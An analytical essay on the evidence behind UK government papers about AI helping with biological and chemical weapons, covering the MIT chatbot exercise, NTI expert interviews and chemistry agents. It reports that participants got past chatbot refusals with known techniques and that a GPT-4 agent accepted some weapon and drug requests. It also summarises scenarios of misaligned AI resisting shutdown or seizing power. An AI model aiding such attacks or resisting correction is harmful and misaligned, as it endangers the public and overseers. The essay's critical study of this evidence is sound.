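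The yardstick's terms allow a new version of the earlier four-stage calculation, again as an illustration and not an estimate of any real danger. Suppose that each of the four steps is "likely" to succeed and that they are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at another. The chance of completing all four is the product of the four probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

An attack that requires four steps will probably fail even if each step is "likely" to succeed. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 9 percent chance of success at the bottom of the "likely" band (0.55⁴) and about 32 percent at the top (0.75⁴).

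Suppose that AI removes almost all the difficulty from one step, so that its success goes from "likely" to "almost certain". The overall chance rises to between 16 and 42 percent, so the attack is still more likely to fail than to succeed. If the other three steps had been "highly unlikely" instead of "likely", the same help would leave the overall chance below 1 percent. A reader who knows only that one step has become easier therefore can't work out the probability of an attack.

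The steps of a real attack are unlikely to be independent. At the extreme, if anyone who could do one step could do them all, the chance of completing all four would be the same as for a single step, 55 to 75 percent. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If ten groups tried independently, each with a 9 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 62 percent. The better reason to worry about lower barriers may be that they might persuade more people to try. The drafters gave no figure or yardstick term for how many would.

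People find it hard to combine probabilities expressed in words. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Those given exact numbers did significantly better than those given terms such as "likely", and this was true of intelligence analysts as well as others. In the last experiment, numerical ranges gave no advantage over words. A yardstick of ranges can therefore define "likely" for readers without helping them much to combine several such judgements.

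### What readers could check, and the case for publishing

Anyone can check the assessment's wording and logic, and some of its factual claims. For example, a researcher can test whether safeguards vary by comparing what different chatbots refuse to answer. The claim that barriers to making weapons have been falling is much harder to check, because the assessment does not specify which barriers have fallen, by how much or since when. It also does not indicate whether any violent group had shown an interest in using AI this way, which intelligence agencies might know but outsiders would not.

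A version of the assessment with references may well exist. Under PHIA's standards, analysts should keep a fully referenced copy of each product, with notes on the main evidence for every judgement and any evidence against it. If the drafters followed this rule, the government has a record of the evidence behind "Weapon instruction" that the public can't see.

Without sources, readers also can't tell whether the security assessment and the discussion paper support each other. Both describe language models as a possible source of knowledge about weapons, but their drafters may have relied on the same few studies. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* calls this problem circular reporting, in which several assessments repeat material from one source until it looks like corroboration. There is no evidence that this happened here, but outsiders can't rule it out.

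About six weeks after the assessment, Janjeva and colleagues published a more open account in a section with the same heading, "Weapon instruction". Its ten footnotes cite four published works and three interviews. The interviews are anonymous, but the notes give the date of each and indicate whether the person worked in government or academia. The section also explains why AI's help might not go far. An unskilled person may not know what to ask or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and working with a pathogen takes specialised, hands-on skill. The government's assessment mentioned hands-on skill only as "tacit knowledge", in brackets, and left out the first point.

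There was a good case for publishing the assessment without its sources. Intelligence agencies can't usually name their sources without losing them, and a detailed account of the evidence on this subject might itself help an attacker. The government may have had to choose between a short paper without sources and no paper. It wanted AI companies, academics and the delegates at Bletchley Park to reach a shared understanding of the risks, and most of them had no access to British intelligence. Sunak called publication a "highly unusual step" and defended it as being honest with people. The assessment is also calmer than Sunak's speech. It warns that "disproportionate public anxiety" could keep people from adopting a useful technology, and paragraph 7 states that the obstacles to a sophisticated attack were likely to last.

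Defence Intelligence had also recently published intelligence that readers had to take on trust at first. It posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter a week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, then published regular assessments of the war. Events soon showed whether the plan was right. The claims about weapons cannot be tested this way, because years without an attack would be consistent with every statement in the security assessment about what AI "can" or "could" do.

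PHIA's history is a reason for caution. The government set up the team in response to Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which followed the invasion of Iraq. One of Butler's criticisms was that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons left out the secret assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The 2023 security assessment is far more restrained, and no one has shown that its drafters removed any warnings. But like the dossier, it was a public paper that drew on intelligence, touched on chemical and biological weapons, and left readers unable to judge how strong the evidence was. The need to protect sources can explain the missing footnotes but not the missing confidence ratings, since marking the entry on weapons "low" or "moderate" would have revealed nothing about where the information came from.

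## What the Government Office for Science annex said and left out

*Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), the foresight annex by GO-Science, extends further into the future than the other two papers and covers weapons the least. It mentions biological weapons in only one sentence, in an imagined account of the year 2030, and does not mention chemical weapons.

### One sentence about 2030

The sentence comes from "Unpredictable advanced AI", the first of the annex's five scenarios. In it, AI improves steadily for most of the 2020s but still needs human supervision. Then open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use and change, combine several AI systems with other programs to make highly capable AI agents. These agents can plan and carry out complex tasks on their own, and they have few safeguards. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent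 and severe, and in 2030 the intelligence services start to learn of terrorist groups "trying to develop bioweapons using these tools".

GO-Science did not specify what the agents do for the terrorists, how far the groups have got or whether they are likely to succeed. The annex also omits the obstacles that appear in both of the other papers, such as the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of obtaining materials. It mentions supply chains only for computer chips.

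The annex comes closest to mentioning a dangerous chemical in an example of an image recognition error. OpenAI's GPT-4 identified the chemical structure of xylazine, a veterinary sedative, as vitamin B1. Such errors would seriously hinder anyone who relied on a model for chemistry, but GO-Science used the example only to make a point about computer vision.

Some of this brevity was deliberate, since GO-Science left current risks to other publications, including the security assessment. That paper's entry on weapons is also short. GO-Science listed "technology convergence" among the subjects that deserved more attention than it had given them, and that subject would include the combination of AI with biotechnology.

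### How GO-Science built the scenarios

Officials use foresight scenarios to test policies. They imagine that the world has turned out as a scenario describes and ask whether a policy would still work. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which presents the office's five scenarios in full, explains how it produced them.

The team began with 27 uncertain factors, drawn from desk research and expert workshops, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both very important and hard to predict. These were the capability of AI, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the state of international relations. For each one, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, might be mainly in the hands of large technology companies, or open to small firms and open-source developers. This gave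 32 possible combinations, and the team removed those that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, leaving 13. Experts then voted for a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and the team wrote a story around each.

The procedure does not measure likelihood. The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the appearance of a bioweapons plot in one of the five does not mean it has a 20 percent chance of happening. Nor could anyone simply assign the scenarios probabilities that total 100 percent, because that requires outcomes that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. GO-Science expected the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios, and it deliberately left out largely benign ones.

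It also assumed no new action by the UK government, so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. The bioweapons plot therefore takes place in a Britain that has passed no new rules on AI. This assumption makes the scenarios useful for planning but even less like forecasts, because GO-Science itself considered it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

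"Unpredictable advanced AI", the only scenario with a bioweapons plot, also has an unusual combination of scores, with 5 out of 5 for both capability and open access. Experts at the workshops thought high capability fitted better with controlled access, because the most capable models would probably need amounts of data and computing power that only large companies could afford. Most of those consulted for *Future risks of frontier AI* did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading laboratories. The scenario therefore depends on a breakthrough that reduces the computing power needed. GO-Science thought this was possible, but it would have surprised most of the experts.

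That weakness in the story doesn't show that such a plot is improbable. Terrorists might instead get past the safeguards on a company's model, or use a stolen one. GO-Science included a leak of a leading company's models among its "wildcards", events it considered possible but not likely by 2030. The other four scenarios aren't reassuring either, because GO-Science explained that each story concentrates on its most notable problems and that these also occur to a lesser extent in the others.

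### General statements that could cover weapons

Outside the scenarios, two phrases are broad enough to include biological and chemical weapons. One is "reducing barriers to access harmful information", which GO-Science listed in both the summary and paragraph 77 among today's risks that might grow in scale. It did not specify the information, which could be about weapons, drugs or hacking. It also gave no source for the claim and did not compare AI with web search. Even if the phrase covers weapons, it refers only to knowledge of them.

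In paragraph 85, GO-Science sorted future risks into eight categories, starting with "Providing new capabilities to a malicious actor". This is closer to the idea of uplift, but it is only a category name, and GO-Science did not claim that AI had given anyone such a capability or predict when it might. In paragraph 84, it said that a new capability becomes a new risk only if the measures for managing it also fail.

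GO-Science was more specific about misuse when it compared open and closed models, warning that making a model available to many people increases the risk of misuse by malicious actors. It also noted that outside developers can find faults in an open model. It did not distinguish between crimes that need only a computer and those that need a laboratory. Someone planning a fraud may need little more than the model, but someone planning a biological attack would have several other requirements to meet. Open release may therefore matter less for weapons than for fraud, at least while those other requirements remain hard to meet.

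### Misuse and existential risk

The summary and the body of the annex differ on whether misuse could pose an existential threat, which GO-Science took to mean human extinction or the collapse of society. In the summary, GO-Science wrote that it could not rule out such a threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways its developers did not intend. Paragraph 86, in the body, contains nearly the same statement without the word "misused".

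The explanation that follows has no place for a terrorist with a chatbot. According to paragraph 88, a model can pose an existential risk only if it has some control over systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or financial systems, and can defeat attempts to stop it. Paragraph 89 gives three ways this might come about:

- A misaligned system resists correction and being switched off.
- One company's model comes to control several key systems, which then fail unexpectedly.
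- People become irreversibly dependent on systems that they do not fully understand.

In the pathway about a single company, misuse appears only as one of the reasons the key systems fail. If a chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon, the model would not need to control anything, and switching it off afterwards would not undo the harm. GO-Science's list of capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely includes self-improvement and the ability to evade shutdown, but not knowledge of biology.

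*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), one of the works GO-Science cited for the pathways, discusses bioterrorism, so GO-Science had a source on the subject. It may have judged that even a terrible biological attack would fall short of extinction or collapse. That view would be defensible, but it would not explain why the summary includes the word "misused".

The summary also says that many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely". The annex ends with the same probability yardstick as the security assessment, on which "highly unlikely" means a 10 to 20 percent chance, which would be alarming for human extinction. But paragraph 87 says the same experts see a "very low likelihood", so GO-Science was probably using "highly unlikely" in its everyday sense. It seems to have followed the yardstick elsewhere, as in its judgement that models are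 "almost certain" to become more capable. It did not apply any of the yardstick's terms to weapons.

### What changed in the later reports

In October 2023 GO-Science promised the full scenarios report "shortly". The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. It contains more about weapons than the annex does, including a reference to chemical weapons.

In the chapter on evidence, GO-Science wrote that advances that help scientists understand pathogens and develop diagnostics could also assist "biological or chemical terrorist plots". Its example was MegaSyn, software that the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used to generate a list of 40,000 potentially toxic substances overnight. GO-Science left open whether the substances would be toxic if made. The example is also a poor fit for a report on general-purpose models, since MegaSyn is a specialised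 tool for designing molecules.

The scenario became more alarming too. The terrorist groups were "trying to develop" bioweapons in the 2023 annex, but in the full report they are "developing" them and "it now seems only a matter of time" before a plot succeeds. GO-Science gave no new evidence for the change and didn't need to, because the scenario is fiction written to test policy. But someone who quoted the "matter of time" line out of context would make it look like a forecast of a successful attack.

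In June 2026 GO-Science replaced the whole set of scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It dropped "Unpredictable advanced AI" as a separate scenario, along with the bioweapons plot, and merged some of the scenario's themes into a new one called "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at almost all intellectual tasks.

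None of the five new scenarios explicitly mentions biological or chemical weapons. They refer instead to AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities". Readers need the glossary to understand this phrase. Its definition of "dual-use" includes cyber-attacks and the development of both kinds of weapon.

| Report | Scenario | Capability score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | Terrorist groups try to develop bioweapons |
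| January 2024 | Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | Terrorist groups develop bioweapons, and success seems a matter of time |
| June 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | Malicious actors could use dual-use capabilities to cause serious harm |
| June 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | Even unsophisticated actors could misuse dual-use capabilities, with severe results |

(The 2023 annex did not print scores, so the first row uses those from the full report.)

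The vaguer language hides a substantial change. The earlier reports placed the plot in a scenario with the highest capability score. By 2026 GO-Science saw a danger even in "Open Frontier", where progress slows and the score is 1. It wrote in its main findings that dual-use scientific capabilities could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". The two scales differ, and a score of 1 in the 2026 report still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, but the danger no longer depends on a surprising breakthrough. The "Take-Off" scenario also adds the possibility of a misaligned AI system using such capabilities to gain or keep power, so the threat no longer comes only from terrorists.

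GO-Science's annex on the evidence names the weapons explicitly, listing the development of "chemical and biological weapons or other illegal items" among malicious uses. It then gives examples of cyber-espionage and of North Korean operatives who used AI to get jobs at American companies, but no example or source for weapons. The annex still doesn't discuss tacit knowledge or access to materials, and GO-Science again declined to estimate the likelihood of any scenario.

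The 2026 report makes its strongest statement in its introduction, where GO-Science wrote that AI systems had crossed "critical thresholds in 2025" and had been found to "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". It did not explain what the thresholds were or mention weapons in that sentence. The lines just before it are about software. There, GO-Science cited figures from METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI system can complete. At a success rate of around 50 percent, the length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science cautioned that these figures did not imply that AI systems could work as independently in other fields, so they can't support a claim about biology.

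For the claim about thresholds, GO-Science cited only a May 2025 announcement of new safeguards by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. New safeguards would support GO-Science's wording if the company introduced them because it had found that a model was dangerous, but not if it did so because it couldn't yet be sure that the model was safe. GO-Science's sentence also refers to "AI systems" in general, although the announcement is about one company's own safeguards.

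## The evidence that chatbots could guide a novice

The discussion paper's case that a chatbot could guide a beginner towards a biological weapon rests mainly on two works, a one-hour classroom exercise and a set of expert interviews. Neither measured how much more a chatbot would help than web search.

### The classroom exercise

The exercise took place in a course called "Safeguarding the Future" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported the results in June 2023. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, conceived the exercise and was the paper's senior author.

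Nine to twelve students and instructors without a scientific background took part, in three groups of three or four. People with graduate-level training in the sciences were left out. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) called the participants undergraduates, but the preprint does not give their level of study. They differed somewhat from ordinary novices because they had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they knew that someone might try to start a pandemic on purpose. The preprint also describes them as "highly intelligent".

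The groups had one hour to get chatbots to take them through conceiving, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. At the end, each group reported what it had found and how much work it had taken to word the questions. Those reports are the study's only data. The researchers kept no detailed records of questions and answers, and did not repeat questions to see whether the answers changed.

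The groups reported that the chatbots' answers covered possible agents, the general ways scientists obtain them, published laboratory protocols, suppliers and their safeguards, and the option of paying someone else to do the laboratory work, though not every group got every kind of answer. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer two of the groups, which got around the refusals with known techniques. The third group was never refused.

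Soice and colleagues concluded that the results "suggest that LLMs [large language models] will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as someone credibly identifies such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Their warning was mainly about a discovery that nobody had yet published, since they did not think any of the agents the chatbots had named was especially likely to cause a pandemic if released deliberately. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the process of reliably causing one, "and certainly not in the course of an hour". They blamed this more on gaps in public knowledge about suitable agents than on any weakness in the models.

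They made firmer claims towards the end of the preprint. In the discussion they wrote that the results "demonstrate" that AI can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks, and that students without relevant training could use chatbots to get through the process of "identifying and acquiring" dangerous pathogens. But nobody in the exercise tried to acquire anything. In the final section, on methods, the authors called the study "a qualitative classroom exercise" and said they had published it because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning.

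In the discussion paper, the department says studies have shown that systems "may provide instruction" on acquiring biological and chemical materials. This is more cautious than the preprint's conclusion. The exercise supports the claim for biological materials but not for chemical ones, at least if "chemical materials" means the ingredients of chemical weapons, as readers would naturally assume in a passage about such weapons. The groups looked only for pathogens, and the only chemicals that came up were ordinary laboratory supplies.

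The exercise gives better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. Testing whether a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request only requires making the request, not a control group. Within an hour, three groups of non-scientists obtained answers that the developers would presumably have preferred to withhold. Without records, nobody can calculate how often the chatbots refused, but the finding that refusals were easy to get round doesn't depend on the exact rate.

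### Correct answers and usable answers

Soice and colleagues judged for themselves that the chatbots had mostly made the suggestions an expert would make. They did not score the answers against a list of correct ones or ask outside experts to do so. Because they knew the subject, they noticed that the answers about one candidate agent left out an essential requirement. A beginner relying on those answers would probably have learned of it only by failing.

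One omission can matter a lot in a long procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure has ten steps and a chatbot describes each one correctly 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten descriptions are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A reader who sampled a few answers would think them very good, yet most attempts to follow the whole procedure would go wrong somewhere. A useful test therefore has to check whether the whole plan would work, as well as whether the individual answers look expert.

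Nobody did any laboratory work either, and the participants did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol. Soice and colleagues thought this mattered little, because published protocols are already so detailed that there is "little need" for a chatbot's help with them. That argument weakens their own case, because if the published instructions are enough, the chatbots' main contribution was to find and explain them, and a search engine can at least find them. The argument also leaves out tacit knowledge, which even a detailed protocol cannot fully convey. Soice and colleagues suggested outsourcing as a way around that problem, but the exercise did not test whether any company would have accepted such an order.

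The participants could use search engines throughout the hour, so it isn't clear how much of what they found came from the chatbots. Allowing this was realistic, because a real attacker would use search engines as well as chatbots. But a controlled test would compare people who had both with people who had only web search, and the exercise didn't include the second group.

### How a control group changes the result

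Suppose that researchers ask 200 beginners to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. They draw lots to give 100 of them a chatbot and web search, and the other 100 web search alone. Experts who don't know which plan came from which group then mark each one as workable or not. In the chatbot group 30 people succeed, and in the control group 25 do. (All these numbers are invented.)

Uplift = 30% − 25% = 5 percentage points

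Without the control group, the researchers might credit the chatbot with all 30 successes, although about 25 of those people would probably have succeeded anyway. The headline "30 percent of beginners succeed with AI" would be true, but it would suggest an effect six times its real size.

Assigning people to groups by lot makes it likely that the groups are similar at the start. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might be better with computers, and the comparison would partly measure that skill. The control group needs web search because that is what a person without a chatbot would use. A comparison with people who had no help at all would make any chatbot look powerful. The experts should not know who used the chatbot, in case they expect more from one group.

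A control group does not remove the effects of chance. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between two such groups would typically vary from one trial to the next, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that distance on either side of the result, from roughly −7 to +17 points. The trial would therefore be consistent with a chatbot that slightly hindered its users or one that helped them a lot. The researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true uplift of 5 points. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a later trial that did take place in a laboratory and had an internet-only control group, had only 153 participants altogether.

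The MIT exercise was far too small to measure a success rate, let alone uplift. It didn't define success, but even if all three groups had succeeded, the true success rate could have been as low as 29 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody measured the rate for web search alone, so it could have been zero, as high as the rate with chatbots, or higher.

A difference in percentage points also does not show how useful the help would be to an attacker. If beginners with a chatbot succeeded no more often but finished in two days instead of two weeks, the calculation above would give an uplift of zero. Researchers can address this by measuring time as well as success. Measuring whether a chatbot makes more people try is harder, because everyone in a trial attempts the task.

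### Criticism of the exercise, and replies

In early November 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn published the most detailed criticism, *Propaganda or Science*. It began as a check on the footnotes of a different policy paper, about whether companies should release powerful models openly. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological weapons in that paper and found that the only relevant experiment was the one at MIT.

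1a3orn proposed that evidence on this subject should show both that the model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lack of information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The MIT exercise did not address the first condition. Soice and colleagues had no group that used only a search engine, and, as 1a3orn pointed out, they did not discuss how easily a beginner could have found the same material online.

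1a3orn made "a handful of Google searches" and reported that most of the alarming information was very easy to find. This is a fair challenge but weak evidence, since it is even less formal than the exercise. It also has its own bias, because 1a3orn had read the preprint and knew what to look for, whereas the participants had to find out what questions to ask. If chatbots help beginners at all, they may well help most with finding those questions.

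*Propaganda or Science* makes a stronger complaint about how others used the exercise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which GO-Science cited in its annex, relies on the MIT preprint for a claim that general-purpose AIs can provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens, but the participants did not obtain such instructions. Sandbrink's preprint, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which the department also cited, also refers to the exercise. Sandbrink argued that language models could make existing knowledge more accessible and so lower the barriers to misuse, but left open how much better they were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects.

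Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) later made the same objection in an academic review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They wrote that the exercise lacked "a critical baseline", a comparison with information from sources such as the internet, but acknowledged that Soice and colleagues had presented their findings as exploratory. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the review, had been on the panel that commented on the discussion paper.

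Soice and Esvelt wrote a follow-up preprint with seven others in October 2023. The participants had some training in biology, from college to graduate level. They tried to work out whether they could obtain a particular dangerous virus, using web search and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The researchers had altered one version to remove its safeguards. They marked the chat logs against a checklist of the information someone would need, which was an improvement on the classroom exercise. The participants found several of the necessary pieces, but not all. There was again no group with web search alone for comparison, and the researchers had compiled the checklist from material already available online and in scientific journals.

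In the follow-up, the researchers answered the objection about web search. They argued that models help people to understand a complicated subject quickly and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act on something that looks easy. In a passage that 1a3orn quoted, they wrote that "our claim is not that LLMs provide information that is otherwise unattainable".

This argument is better than its critics allowed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt something using web search and 25 succeed. If chatbots made the task look easy enough for 200 people to attempt it, 50 would succeed at the same rate, although a controlled trial would find no uplift. However, neither study collected evidence that chatbots make people more willing to try. 1a3orn also objected that someone could have made the same argument against search engines. That is true,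 but it doesn't refute the argument, because search engines may have made some crimes more common. It does show that deciding what to do about chatbots also requires weighing their benefits.

An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with which Soice and Esvelt were both affiliated, replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current language models increased the risk, and wanted to see the follow-up repeated with a control group. But the employee defended the researchers on the grounds that people who work on biological risks often have examples in mind that they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public evidence may look weaker than their reasons. The employee conceded that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information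 should hold the public part of their reasoning to an especially high standard. Readers of the government's security assessment have a similar problem, since they cannot check any secret evidence behind it.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews

The department's other main source, the NTI report by Carter and colleagues, takes its evidence on language models largely from the interviews and did not involve a test. The interviewees and other experts then discussed the preliminary findings from the interviews at the online workshop.

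An appendix names 27 participants but doesn't show who gave an interview and who only came to the workshop. Four worked for AI companies, two at Google DeepMind and one each at Anthropic and OpenAI. Two were American government officials. Others worked at the research institute RAND, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, or companies that make DNA or design proteins, and many were academic biologists. Almost all were at British or American institutions. As a group they knew much more about biology and biosecurity than the eight people who reviewed the discussion paper, so the department had good reason to rely on their views.

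Nearly all the experts raised the possibility that someone could use a language model to learn how to cause harm with a biological agent, but they disagreed about how useful that information would be. Some doubted that it would add much to what a person could learn from a web search or a video of someone carrying out the work.

They also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge a model could teach, and how much a person would need to produce a harmful agent, make enough of it and deliver it. Someone who thinks models are poor teachers might still worry if little practical skill is necessary. Many of the experts in laboratory bioscience thought that producing a pathogen would take significant resources, infrastructure and several kinds of expertise, whatever a chatbot could explain. But one expert believed that recent advances in virology had lowered one of the technical barriers.

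A novice might get around a lack of skill by outsourcing laboratory work. Carter and colleagues reported that language models had directed users to companies that do such work for others, but found it unclear whether a malicious customer could get one to cooperate. Several experts thought the possibility serious enough to justify more oversight of these companies.

Most interviewees thought current models unlikely to propose biological agents beyond the established risks, because the models draw on readily available information. A few believed that models could already suggest simple variants of known pathogens that might be more harmful, or would soon be able to. Some AI experts, but not all, were optimistic that developers would greatly reduce hallucination within five years. Experts in biological weapons said that much of the difficulty in making an effective weapon lies in predicting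 how it will behave after release, and they thought AI was far from being able to do that. The department did not mention this obstacle in the discussion paper.

It is hard to tell how evenly the experts were split on these questions, because Carter and colleagues used words such as "a few", "some" and "many" without giving counts. If 30 people answered a question, "some" could mean four or fourteen. The report also does not explain how NTI chose the experts, so even exact counts would not have shown what the wider field believed. But the interviews were well suited to finding out which arguments informed people took seriously, and the report describes those arguments in detail.

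Carter and colleagues sometimes cited research as well as their interviews. For example, they wrote that current models appeared to be most useful to people with less expertise in a subject. This bears directly on whether a chatbot could guide a novice, but the three studies in the footnote are about productivity in jobs such as programming, and none is about biology. A model that helps a junior programmer may not help a beginner in a laboratory, since a programmer can run the code and immediately see whether it works.

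Carter and colleagues cited the MIT exercise as the source for their statement about outsourcing, and the list of participants includes both Esvelt and Sandbrink. This overlap is another reason not to treat the two works as independent evidence. It was not improper, because the field was small and a report without Esvelt and Sandbrink would have been worse.

### Whether the report supports the six notes

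This table adds the page numbers missing from the six notes that cite the NTI report in the UK government's discussion paper.

| Note | The department's claim | Pages in the NTI report | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | Experts disagree about the size of the risk | 5, 24 | Full |
| 194 | Models give tailored knowledge and laboratory instructions that someone could exploit | 15, 24–26 | Full, but as expert opinion |
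| 196 | Models have some ability to design experiments and find out why they fail | 15–16 | Full, for published methods |
| 203 | Design tools can make simple new proteins and support the engineering of agents with several desired properties | 16–19, 27–28 | Good for simple proteins, weak for combinations |
| 207 | Some expect models to make instructions more accessible, partly by generating images and video, and science to become more automated | 15, 20–22, 25 | Good for automation, but images and video appear only as inputs |
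| 208 | Significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work | 5, 24, 26 | Full, and the barriers also apply to known agents |

Four of the six notes are accurate, and the other two are partly right. The claims about language models in notes 194 and 196 are accurate, but the department left out the disagreement that accompanies them in the report. Note 193 mentions a disagreement about biosecurity in general, but not that the experts disagreed about whether a chatbot's instructions were much more useful than a web search.

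Pages 16 and 25, which record that disagreement, could have supplied the missing footnote for the department's own reservation about web search.

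## The evidence on chemistry agents and biological design tools

In the discussion paper, the UK government also claimed that AI can go beyond explaining a procedure and do some of the work itself, by running laboratory robots and operating specialised scientific software. It cited two chemistry preprints from April 2023, each describing an AI agent built around a language model.

### How the two chemistry agents worked

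In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) built an agent with GPT-4 as its planner. GPT-4 could issue four commands: search the web, run a calculation, consult an instrument's documentation, or run an experiment. Other parts of the system executed each command and returned the result as text, which GPT-4 used to choose the next command. Experiments could be sent to a cloud lab, to a person as written instructions, or to a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between the small wells of a plate.

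The first experiments used coloured liquids. When asked to colour every other line of a plate, the agent wrote a program that did roughly that. In the hardest test, it had to carry out two standard reactions for joining molecules. The agent looked up the conditions, chose suitable ingredients from the solutions on the robot, calculated the volumes and wrote the program. It got the name of a heating module wrong and corrected the mistake by consulting the documentation, which it needed because the module had come out after GPT-4's training data ended. Chemical analysis found the intended product in both mixtures.

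The preprint mostly describes individual examples. The journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), has more measurements, but it came out in December, too late for the discussion paper. The researchers asked several models how to make seven ordinary compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and marked the answers from 1 to 5. A 3 meant correct chemistry without step-by-step instructions, and anything lower was a failure. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four of the compounds. It scored only 3 for ibuprofen, but every model without web search got ibuprofen wrong. The researchers acknowledged that the marking was subjective, and nobody tested the written answers in a laboratory.

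They also had the agent play a game in which it chose the conditions for a reaction and tried to improve the yield over at most 20 turns. They scored each turn like this:

Normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

A score of 1 is the best possible result, and 0 is no better than choosing at random. If the average yield were 40 percent and the best 90 percent, a choice that yielded 75 percent would score 0.7. GPT-4's scores rose as the game went on, which suggests it was learning from earlier results. The yields came from published data, so the game tested reasoning and not laboratory work.

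The journal version also discloses more about the help the agent had. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. The agent needed a hint to solve one puzzle about identifying colours. When it ran a caffeine sample at a commercial cloud lab, an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues concluded that such laboratories need automated quality control.

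The other system, ChemCrow, had more tools. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 of them, including programs that search the literature, predict the product of a reaction and plan how to make a compound. GPT-4 wrote down its reasoning, named a tool and its input, waited for the result, and repeated the cycle until it had an answer. The tools made up for weaknesses in GPT-4, which could not reliably turn a chemical's name into its structure on its own.

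Given short requests, ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts and ran them on a robotic platform owned by IBM. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example for using too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until the platform accepted it. ChemCrow also helped chemists find a new light-absorbing compound. They had asked for peak absorption at 369 nanometres, and the compound they made peaked at 336.

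Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow's answers on 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools. They judged whether the chemistry was correct, how good the reasoning was and how much of the task had been completed. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, ChemCrow scored 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 scored 4.79. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks, such as describing how to make paracetamol, where it could rely on memory.

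Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark the answers, and it gave higher marks to those produced without tools because they were fluent and looked complete. A beginner who can't check the chemistry might make the same mistake. Tests of models for dangerous knowledge could also go wrong in this way if another model marks the answers.

Neither team tested whether its agent helped beginners. Bran and colleagues wrote that ChemCrow "lowers barriers for non-experts", but the four chemists judged its answers, not how well people worked with and without it. GPT-4 had no web search in the comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the chemistry tools and how much from looking things up. Bran, Cox and colleagues added in the published article, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), that someone with access to the same tools could use them individually,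 "with likely the same result". The gain for a trained chemist may therefore be mainly convenience.

### Misuse tests and safeguards

Boiko and colleagues tested whether their agent would help make controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. It complied with four of eleven requests (36 percent), producing a plan and starting to consult the documentation. It refused two immediately and five after looking up the substance. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The researchers called the figure alarming but were more worried that some of the refusals would be easy to bypass.

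The test is too small to give a reliable rate. Even if the eleven requests had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 69 percent. The 36 percent also combines drugs with weapons, and it counts requests the agent accepted, whether or not the resulting plans would have worked. The test does show that in the spring of 2023, GPT-4's built-in safeguards did not reliably stop an agent based on it from accepting such requests.

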